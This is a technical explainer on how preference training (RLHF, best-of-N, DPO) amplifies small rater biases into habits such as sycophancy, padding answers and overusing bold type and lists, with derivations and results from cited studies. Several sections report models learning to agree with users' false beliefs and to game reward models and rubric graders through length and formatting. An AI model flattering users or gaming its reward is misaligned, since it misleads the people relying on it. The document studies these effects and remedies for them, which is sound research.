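Real answers differ in many ways at once, so the example needs a more general form. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's share under the ideal model is the reference model's average of $g\,e^{r/\beta}$, divided by $Z(x)$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ alone. A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, so subtracting the original share gives

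$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The trait becomes more common exactly when it correlates with the weight $e^{r/\beta}$ among the reference model's own answers. For a trait that is either present or absent, the right-hand side becomes

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

where $p$ is the original share, $m_1$ the average weight of answers with the trait and $m_0$ that of the others. In the example at a β of 0.1, $m_1$ is 7.4, $m_0$ is 1 and $Z$ is 2.9. The change is 0.21 × 6.4 / 2.9, or 46 percentage points, which takes 30% to 76%.

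The factor $p(1-p)$ is zero if all or none of the reference model's answers have the trait, so this process needs some variation to start from. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found one form of sycophancy, deference to a claim in the prompt, in every base model they tested, but another form, giving up an answer after an objection, mostly arises in later training.

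Under weak optimization, when β is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. The change is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(g,\, r)$$

and its direction depends only on which group has the higher average reward. For the closing offer at a β of 1, this predicts a rise of 4.2 points, close to the exact 4.4. At a β of 0.05 it predicts a rise of 84 points, which would put the share above 100%.

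Under strong optimization, a few very high scores can matter more than the averages. Suppose that every answer with an offer scores 1, while 90% of the answers without one score 0 and the other 10% score 3. Answers with an offer have the higher average, 1 against 0.3, and at a β of 2 their share rises from 30% to 34%. At a β of 0.5, where optimization is stronger, the answers that score 3 become much more common, and the share with an offer falls to 7%.

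Best-of-N follows a similar rule. Let $U(y)$ be the fraction of the reference model's answers that score no higher than $y$. If there are no ties, $y$ beats the other $N-1$ answers with probability $U(y)^{N-1}$, and the trait's share changes by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

Because only the ranking counts, even a tiny reward advantage can decide the outcome when nothing else differs. In the closing-offer example, answers of the same kind tie, so the selected answer lacks an offer only if all N answers lack one. The share of selected answers with an offer is therefore $1 - 0.7^N$, which is 76% for four answers and 94% for eight. If answers also vary in quality, with scores normally distributed and a standard deviation of 1 point, selecting the best of 16 raises the share only to about 38%, because quality decides most of the rankings.

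### How ideal are the assumptions?

The mathematics assumes unlimited ratings, a reward model that can fit them perfectly and a language model that reaches the exact optimum. The last assumption greatly affects the numbers. If quality varies as in the best-of-16 example, the ideal model still makes the offer 76% of the time at a β of 0.1, but its answers would also score ten standard deviations above the reference model's average, which no real training run achieves. At a β of 0.5, the ideal model would score only two standard deviations above that average and make the offer 39% of the time. Real training may improve some traits faster than others, though, and a stock offer is probably much easier to learn than a better answer.

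The ratings also have to produce a reward gap. For agreement with a false belief, the gap can come only from mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the ratings fit the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in average reward equals the average log-odds that an agreeing answer is preferred to a correcting one.

Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than correction. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the rest are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so corrections have the higher average reward. If the ratings don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the average log-odds and the average difference in reward can even differ in sign. Shapira and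 colleagues constructed a four-answer example in which the log-odds favored agreement by 0.32 on average, while the best-fitting rewards favored correction by 0.07.

### Do reward models favor agreement?

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in real reward models with factual questions, to which they added either a user's mistaken guess or an objection to the model's first answer. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to be accurate and correct any mistake. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

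The reward models gave a higher average score to agreeing with the error than to correcting it on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, with similar results for all three. Some of the gap may reflect style, because the instructions could also have made the agreeing answers more encouraging or less hedged, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length. Developers of commercial models often use much larger reward models, for which the share could be different.

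The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts the direction of change. They applied best-of-N to a different model, a version of Llama 3 8B after SFT, without telling it to agree or correct. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic where correction had. This result is partly built in, since the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. But the test also shows that a gap measured on one model's instructed answers predicts the direction of change in another model's ordinary answers. A version of the Llama model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT version, but this compares only two models.

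### How slight are real biases?

The 55% figure is invented, but it is close to what Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to grade how strongly each answer in three sets of human ratings validated the user's claims. The last column excludes ties.

| Dataset | Preferred answer validates more | Equally | Less | Win rate of the more validating answer |
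|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

These win rates don't measure a taste for flattery alone, because the answers also differed in other ways and agreeing with the user is often right. The preference for validation was also clear when the user had made a correct factual claim. When the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, more validating answers won more often than they lost by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, but lost slightly more often than they won in Community Alignment.

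In a separate experiment that did not use these ratings, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning, using a language model as the judge. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. For each value, they trained one model with a judge that emphasized it and another with a judge that emphasized its opposite.

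After 10 steps, the models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The gap was 1.66 points after 500 steps and 2.95 after 1,000, when the rates were 39.88% and 36.93%. By then, all 20 pairs differed in the expected direction, whereas 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. So the judge's bias grew into a bias in the model, but after 1,000 steps it was still far from the near-universal habit that the ideal solution allows. The experiment doesn't test the formula's numbers, because it didn't hold the reward advantage of agreement at a set value as the example does.

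### The smallest penalty that stops the growth

One remedy is to subtract points from every answer with the unwanted trait. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty $\lambda$ that prevents training from making the trait more common. Subtracting $\lambda$ from the reward multiplies the average weight $m_1$ by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$. The trait keeps its original share if both groups then have the same average weight:

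$$m_1\,e^{-\lambda/\beta} = m_0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If $m_1$ is no larger than $m_0$, the penalty is zero. In the closing-offer example, $m_1$ is $e^{0.2/\beta}$ and $m_0$ is 1, so $\lambda$ equals 0.2 for any β. This penalty cancels the raters' bias and leaves the share at 30%.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models in which the trait is no more common than in the reference model, theirs has the smallest KL divergence from the model that uncorrected RLHF would produce. Their correction also preserves the relative probabilities of answers with the trait, so preferences about everything else still apply among them. For sycophancy, the penalty covers only prompts in which the user's belief is false. Calculating it separately for every prompt would take a great deal of computation, so they also describe a single penalty for all such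 prompts, which prevents sycophancy from increasing on average but not necessarily on each one.

The penalty stops a habit from growing but doesn't remove what the reference model already had. If half of that model's closing offers were unwarranted, the trained model would still make those unwarranted offers.

It also needs a reliable detector. Suppose a detector misses one closing offer in ten because of unusual wording. The missed offers, which make up 3% of the reference model's answers, keep their 0.2-point advantage while the others lose theirs. The total share of offers then rises from 30% to 41% at a β of 0.1, and to 73% at a β of 0.05, where most of the offers use the wording that the detector misses. Agreement is harder to detect than a closing offer because a model can endorse a belief through framing or by leaving out objections.

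Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. That result supports the general approach, but no one has tested whether the smallest penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

### What the KL penalty can and cannot do

The KL penalty already exists to prevent too much optimization, so it might seem to make a separate correction unnecessary. The classic measurements of over-optimization come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on most of these. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and scored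 the results with the gold one. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the method. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, although the score from the smaller reward model keeps rising. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the decline was weaker. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

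In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty kept the model from moving further from its starting point, much as stopping the training early would have done. It didn't improve the gold score that the model reached at a given distance from that point. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

The curves from Gao and colleagues measure how far a reward model departs from its raters, so they don't show any bias in the raters themselves. If the gold model, which stands in for the raters, gave every closing offer of help an extra 0.2 points, a model that always made the offer would count as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out mismatches between the labels and what people really want.

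More ratings allow more optimization before a reward model's errors take over. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{K,\, \log M\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL budget, the largest divergence allowed, and $M$ is the number of comparisons. The best budget therefore rises with the logarithm of the data: ten times as many comparisons justify an increase of about 2.3 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.

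A stock phrase uses little of such a budget. If the model in the example always made the offer and otherwise stayed the same, its KL divergence from the reference model would be $\log(1/0.3)$, or 1.2 nats. That is the divergence usually calculated for best-of-8, a mild form of optimization. A budget too small to allow the habit would also rule out most useful changes. By Aouad and colleagues' rough law, reducing a budget from 12 nats to 1.2 would cut the attainable gain by about two thirds.

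The KL penalty limits how large a bias becomes, but it doesn't distinguish good traits from bad ones. Suppose raters favor worked examples 55% of the time because the examples help them, and 30% of the starting answers include one. Worked examples would then spread exactly as far as closing offers do, and raising β would restrain both equally. Changing β can reverse whether a trait becomes more or less common only in cases such as the one with a few excellent answers, where the distribution of rewards causes the reversal.

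The penalty is also lopsided. It averages over the trained model's answers, so it heavily penalizes answers the reference model would rarely give, but not the loss of answers that used to be common. If the trained model always makes the offer, the KL divergence in the penalty is 1.2 nats, but the divergence in the opposite direction is infinite, because the model can no longer give 70% of the reference model's answers. *ARMOR* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in reinforcement learning runs where over-optimization had begun. Raising β sharply reduced the divergence in the penalty, while the divergence in the opposite direction fell much more slowly.

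The penalty also doesn't correct habits that the reference model already has. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that two answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities at every value of β. If one of two equally good closing phrases is nine times as common as the other before training, it will still be nine times as common afterwards. They propose raising the reward of good but improbable answers. To make these two phrases equally common, the rarer one's reward would have to rise by $\beta \log 9$, which is 0.22 when β is 0.1. In their experiments, this kind of adjustment increased variety without reducing quality.

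Raters may add to the advantage of familiar answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct and found that raters considered answers more helpful when a base model gave them a higher probability. As the discussion of loops showed, a reward for probable text sharpens the reference model. Here, it raises the model's probabilities to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$, where $\alpha$ is the reward's weight on log probability. The researchers estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

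With the lower estimate and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the power is 6.7. Three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would end up at about 97%, 3% and 0.2%. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because *Verbalized Sampling* estimates $\alpha$ from helpfulness ratings and per-token log probabilities, while the formula requires Bradley-Terry scores and the log probability of the whole answer.

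## How much of what RLHF rewards is length?

Preference training turns some slight biases into strong habits, and length is the best-documented case. Researchers noticed early that RLHF made answers longer, but most dismissed the growth as an artifact of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from added length.

They trained Llama 7B models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains questions that call for long answers, and people rated the answers. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD contains conversations for which a language model wrote both answers, one of them after being told to be unhelpful.

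| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Share of the gain at fixed length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| The same with a stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

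The correlations are measured across eight answers to the same prompt. On WebGPT, the raters' bias toward longer answers was slight, about the same as the hypothetical 55% preference for closing offers. Yet the reward model's scores closely followed length, and PPO more than doubled the average answer length.

### Splitting the gain in reward

A higher average reward after PPO can come from better answers of the same length or from a shift towards lengths that score well. To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the two models within each group:

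$$\text{gain at fixed length} = \sum_b w_b\,\big(\bar r^{\,\mathrm{PPO}}_b - \bar r^{\,\mathrm{SFT}}_b\big)$$

Here $\bar r_b$ is a model's average reward in group $b$, and $w_b$ is the group's share of all answers from both models.

Suppose that 80% of the original answers are short and score 0, while 20% are long and score 1. After training, 80% are long, and answers of either length score 0.1 points more than before. The average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.9, but only 0.1 of that 0.7 increase, or 14%, comes from higher scores at the same length.

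On WebGPT the share was 2%, but that figure is based on few comparisons because hardly any answers after PPO were as short as the originals. A run with a stronger KL penalty kept the lengths before and after PPO closer together, and its share was 15%. Stack's share was probably higher because its answers were already close to the length limit before PPO and had little room to grow.

The split also attributes to length the effects of anything else that changes with it. In one WebGPT question, the model had to choose which mixture a magnet can separate. Before PPO, its whole answer was paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards it correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then added a paragraph discussing the cups, the glass, and the sand and salt. If this answer scored higher, the calculation would attribute most of the increase to length, even though the answer had also become correct.

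### A reward for length alone

If the learned reward is mostly length, then a reward for nothing else should work almost as well. Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

which peaks at a target of $L$ tokens: 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. They then compared each model's answers with those of the SFT model, using simulated raters built on OpenAI models.

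| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 230 tokens, 58% wins | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| PPO with the length reward | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| Length reward, no KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of 8 SFT answers | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

Training on the length reward matched training on the reward model almost exactly. The simulated raters may favor longer answers, which would help both methods, but that can't be the full explanation. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer outputs than training on the length reward, but won much less often.

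The KL penalty seems to explain why rewarding length alone worked at least as well as using the reward models. A model can reach a target length by repeating itself, but the reference model gives such text a low probability, so the penalty discourages it. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the model has to write more descriptive answers instead. Their result reflects poorly on the reward models, but it also suggests that some of the added length was useful.

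### Seven attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues then tried to prevent the increase in length. They made four changes to PPO: raising the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12, rescaling rewards by their recent average and spread, subtracting points for length, and skipping updates on long answers.

The other three changed the reward model's training data. One removed pairs until the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one. Another added 25% more pairs, each ranking a dispreferred answer to the prompt above an answer to a different prompt. The third kept only pairs whose answers an earlier reward model had scored almost equally. The win rates below are against standard PPO.

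| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| SFT model, no PPO | 100 tokens, 42% wins | 203 tokens, 42% | 59 tokens, 37% |
| KL coefficient tripled | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |
| Rewards rescaled | 128 tokens, 49% | 249 tokens, 46% | 82 tokens, 41% |
| Length penalized | failed | failed | 72 tokens, 44% |
| Long answers skipped | 127 tokens, 48% | failed | failed |
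| Data balanced by length | no result | 148 tokens, 57% | 82 tokens, 44% |
| Mismatched answers added | 139 tokens, 49% | 256 tokens, 58% | 112 tokens, 44% |
| Only uncertain pairs kept | 141 tokens, 44% | 244 tokens, 44% | 97 tokens, 50% |

None of the changes to PPO kept answers as short as the SFT model's, and none beat standard PPO. In the four failed runs, the reward did not rise during training, which suggests that PPO had trouble improving anything other than length.

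Balancing the data on Stack gave the best result. The answers became shorter than the SFT model's and still beat standard PPO's 57% of the time. But no method worked on all three datasets.

### Why they blame the reward model

The changes to PPO reduced the growth in length, but the gain in reward still came mostly from length. On Stack, better data removed the growth. Another experiment also suggests that the reward model drives the growth. When Singhal and colleagues trained one on ratings of harmlessness, its scores fell with length (a correlation of about −0.3), perhaps because refusals are short and usually harmless. PPO with that reward model did not lengthen answers, so whether PPO lengthens them depends on the reward. However, DPO, which uses no separate reward model, lengthened answers on all three of the original datasets.

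The reward models' scores also reflected little besides length. On WebGPT, the reward model agreed with 61.5% of ratings, compared with 55.7% for always choosing the longer answer. Balancing the data by length reduced the model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward models with 13-billion-parameter ones improved accuracy only slightly.

The researchers trained reward models for five passes through the data to see how this reliance on length develops. For each pair of answers, they recorded the preferred answer's score minus the other's. This difference stayed near zero for most pairs, so the reward models learned little from them. The preferred answer was usually the longer one when its score was much higher, and the shorter one when the reward model mistakenly scored the other answer much higher.

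Singhal and colleagues conclude that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer wins, disproportionately influences the reward model. The pattern fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because any reward model that relied on length would be confidently right and wrong on the same pairs. Training only on uncertain pairs tests the explanation more directly, with mixed results. The correlation with length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT.

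Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack but left it at 0.62 on RLCD, so the reward model there must have learned to favor length from something other than longer responses winning more often.

### How length gets into the ratings

People choose longer answers more often. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) uses 3,200 pairs of answers from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The preferred answer was longer in 1,894 pairs and shorter in 1,083. In the rest, the two answers differed in length by fewer than ten words.

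The length gap between preferred and rejected answers can be larger with AI judges. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160 in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models. When GPT-4 judged answers for the benchmark AlpacaEval, the averages were 325 and 239. The averages were closer, at 198 and 175, in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated specific qualities such as truthfulness. The answers also differed between datasets, so the judges' instructions may not be the only reason the gaps vary.

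Many prompts don't determine how long the answer should be, which is part of the difficulty. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which could call for a few sentences or several pages. The right length depends on whether the user is listening to a voice assistant, reading on a phone or writing a report, which a rater usually doesn't know. A rater may also mind a long answer less than a busy user would, though these studies didn't measure that.

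Longer answers also tend to be more complete. *What Do Digital Traces Predict?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 between the length of students' answers and ratings of their coherence, which hardly changed after adjustment for 17 other features of the text. Raters did not disagree more about longer answers, and length was also weakly associated with factual correctness. Some of the raters' preference for length may therefore be justified.

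Grading against a list of criteria can reward length, because each added point is another chance to meet a criterion. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two current models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, for concise, normal or detailed answers. Median length rose from 506 to 1,905 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 824 to 2,519 for Qwen3.8-Max, and both models' scores rose with length.

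Training on rubric scores can also make answers longer. In an experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers met more of the criteria that required them to include something, but length had essentially no relationship with criteria that required them to leave something out. The longer answers also made more claims, each of which could be wrong.

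This growth is not inevitable. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), training with a different set of criteria reduced the average answer from 683 tokens to 364.

### When a longer answer is better

It is hard to tell useful detail from padding after the fact. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that answers to legal and financial questions grew from about 2,000 to 4,900 tokens during training with every AI grader tested. It leaves open whether the added text was elaboration or a way to raise the grader's score.

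Cutting length indiscriminately can do harm. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with a penalty for every token it wrote. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

Other results suggest that reward models encourage more than length. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares models trained on different prompts with the same kind of reward. On AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts, answers averaged 400 tokens after training on mathematics and 729 after training on chat, compared with 668 for the base model. On mathematics problems, no training run changed the length much. Adjusting for length and formatting lowered the chat-trained models' win rates on another benchmark by 2.4 to 2.9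 points but did not change their ranking.

### Lists, bold type and emojis

Formatting poses the same problem as length, because adding a list is much easier than improving the content. In Chatbot Arena votes, 38.8% of preferred answers contained a list, compared with 31.7% of the others, and 7.6% contained bold type, compared with 4.5%. The gap for bold type was wider when GPT-4 chose between answers on AlpacaEval, where 42.8% of the answers it preferred contained bold type, compared with 16.8% of the others.

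Better models might use more formatting, so Zhang and colleagues also took 200 answers with each feature and removed it, making pairs that differed only in that feature. Counting ties as half a win, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 86.8% and the one with a list 75.8%. Other judges and reward models varied widely. One reward model chose the version with emojis only 15% of the time, while a model trained as a judge chose it 97% of the time.

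They then measured how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. They removed every UltraFeedback answer that contained lists or bold type and trained a reward model on the rest. They added to this data a few pairs in which the formatted version of an answer beat the plain one.

| Biased pairs added | Wins for bold type | Wins for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
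| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The original dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is about 100 pairs at most. So few can be enough because the two answers in each added pair differ only in format. The reward model can reduce its loss on these pairs only by scoring the format itself, and no other pairs offset this effect. Real datasets include formatted answers that lose, so a few hundred biased pairs would probably have less effect on a model trained on them.

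The bias carried over to the language model's answers. Under best-of-N with Llama 3 8B Instruct and a reward model biased towards bold type and lists, the share of answers with bold type rose from 42.8% for a single answer to 51.9% for the best of 256. The share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. If bold type alone had determined the reward, and had been equally likely on every prompt, the best of eight would already have contained it 99% of the time. Other differences in reward must have decided most selections, or some prompts drew no answers with bold type.

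Training had a much stronger effect. Zhang and colleagues started from an SFT model that rarely used bold type and trained it in three ways with the same biased reward model. Offline DPO used answers that the SFT model had written before training. Online DPO collected new answers from the latest model in each of three rounds.

| Model | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.4% | 27.0% |
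| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Online DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |

Offline DPO had almost no bold type to learn from, while each round of online DPO supplied new answers with more of it. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference between the two. Both used 60,000 prompts, and online DPO was already about as biased after its first 20,000 as offline DPO was at the end.

The online version also replaced its reference model after every round, which weakens the KL penalty. If each round reached the ideal solution for the same reward, the second would start from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ and multiply by $e^{r/\beta}$ again. After three rounds the result would be

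$$\pi_3 \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{3r/\beta}$$

the same as a single round with β a third as large. PPO's higher rate may likewise owe something to its KL coefficient, which started at 0.01 compared with 0.1 for DPO.

Such habits can develop without deliberately biased data. Another group's model started from the same SFT checkpoint and was trained through online DPO with an ordinary reward model. It used bold type in 41.5% of its answers.

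### Do current judges and reward models still favor length?

Recent tests of AI judges have had conflicting results. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had five models compare 50 answers with padded versions about 2.8 times as long. The bias score is the share of choices for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the shorter answer had been cut off, all five models chose the longer, more complete one at least 88% of the time.

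*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges, including models released as recently as March 2026. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all of them. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the most biased judges in Soumik's test, had correlations of 0.001 and 0.003.

Soumik kept the content fixed and added padding, while Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers that differed in quality as well as length. A low correlation on ordinary answers doesn't rule out a preference for padding, because the longer answers may have had other faults. Norman and colleagues also warn that their result covers only one set of instructions and one measure. Soumik's padded pairs are better evidence on length bias, although there were few of them and the judges were older models. *MM-JudgeBias*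 (2026) found that judges of answers about images can also favor padding, and that padding affected them more than the order of the answers did.

A reference answer seems to help graders avoid rewarding length for its own sake. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 and Claude models as graders of exam answers, using a rubric that usually included the official solution. Among answers to the same question, length correlated with score at 0.6 to 0.7. This probably reflects completeness rather than bias, because a comparison across the models that wrote the answers showed no advantage for length.

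In Soumik's test, the preference for formatting was stronger and more common than the preference for length. When the content was identical, the bias score for formatted text over plain prose ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

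Reward models have changed more clearly. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer nearly three times as long. An older reward model chose the correct answer far more often when it was verbose. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, chose it more often when it was concise and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one.

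On ordinary prompts, the correlation between reward and length averaged only 0.10 in strength across the five. That is much weaker than the 0.55 to 0.72 in Singhal and colleagues' experiments, though the prompts and answers differed.

Even so, training with a current reward model can lengthen output. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, trained models with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues describe as overcorrected. Output grew by 11% for Qwen3-4B, from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens, and by 10% for GLM-4.7-Flash. These counts include the models' thinking, so they don't show how much longer the visible answers became.

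Little of that output was needed to improve quality. When Weng and colleagues added a bonus for shorter answers among those that already scored well, Qwen3-4B used 2,845 tokens, fewer than before any training, and kept all of its average gain on three benchmarks. GLM-4.7-Flash kept 98% of its gain with 32% fewer tokens than under the quality reward alone.

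## Why does DPO lengthen answers without a reward model?

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it lengthened answers on all three of Singhal and colleagues' datasets. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) made the first detailed study of this effect in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human ratings of assistant conversations (HH-RLHF) and of Reddit post summaries (TL;DR).

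In the conversations, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and dispreferred ones 75.7. In the summaries, they averaged 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average, and a smaller β made them even longer.

Park and colleagues describe these lengths as far outside the training data. This is clearest for the summaries, whose lengths had a standard deviation of only 14 tokens, so twice the average is nearly three standard deviations above it. The standard deviation for the conversations was 74 tokens, so a single answer of twice the average length is not unusual there, though it is unusual for answers to average that length.

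### How a small gap can double the length

DPO aims at the same ideal solution as RLHF, and under that solution a very slight preference for length is enough to double it. Suppose that the reference model has a 1% chance of ending its answer at each token, so its answers average 100 tokens. Suppose also that raters value 100 extra tokens at 0.05 points, which means that the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins 51.2% of the time. The ideal model multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, which here multiplies the chance of continuing at each token by $e^{0.0005/\beta}$:

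$$\text{average length} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99\,e^{0.0005/\beta}}$$

The average is 111 tokens at a β of 0.5, 199 at 0.1 and about 20,000 at 0.05. Real training stops long before answers get that long, and real raters eventually tire of longer answers. But the example shows that a small bias in the data can double the length even if nothing is wrong with the loss.

### A sum over tokens

Some researchers nevertheless blame the loss, because the implicit reward adds up one term per token:

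$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose training raises the log probability of every token by 0.02, making each one about 2% more likely. The gain adds up to 4 over a 200-token answer and 8 over a 400-token answer. Multiplying by a β of 0.1 turns these into 0.4 and 0.8. The longer answer therefore leads by 0.4, an implied win rate of 60%, even though both answers gained equally per token.

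Raising every token's log-probability by the same amount lowers the loss if the longer answer is preferred and raises it if the shorter one is. When longer and shorter answers are preferred equally often, these effects roughly cancel. Summing over tokens can therefore magnify a length imbalance in the data, but it doesn't favor longer answers by itself. If training makes every token less likely, the longer answer's total log-probability falls more than the shorter one's.

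Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the sum of per-token log-ratios that DPO uses as a reward. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO overestimates the reward when the preferred answer is longer, and that such pairs then dominate training. But DPO gives a pair less weight as its reward gap grows, which weakens this argument. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) reports a larger loss on pairs with a longer preferred answer, whereas an overestimated reward would make the loss smaller. The loss would be larger if training had made most tokens less likely, as can happen with likelihood displacement, because each extra token would then tend to lower the sum.

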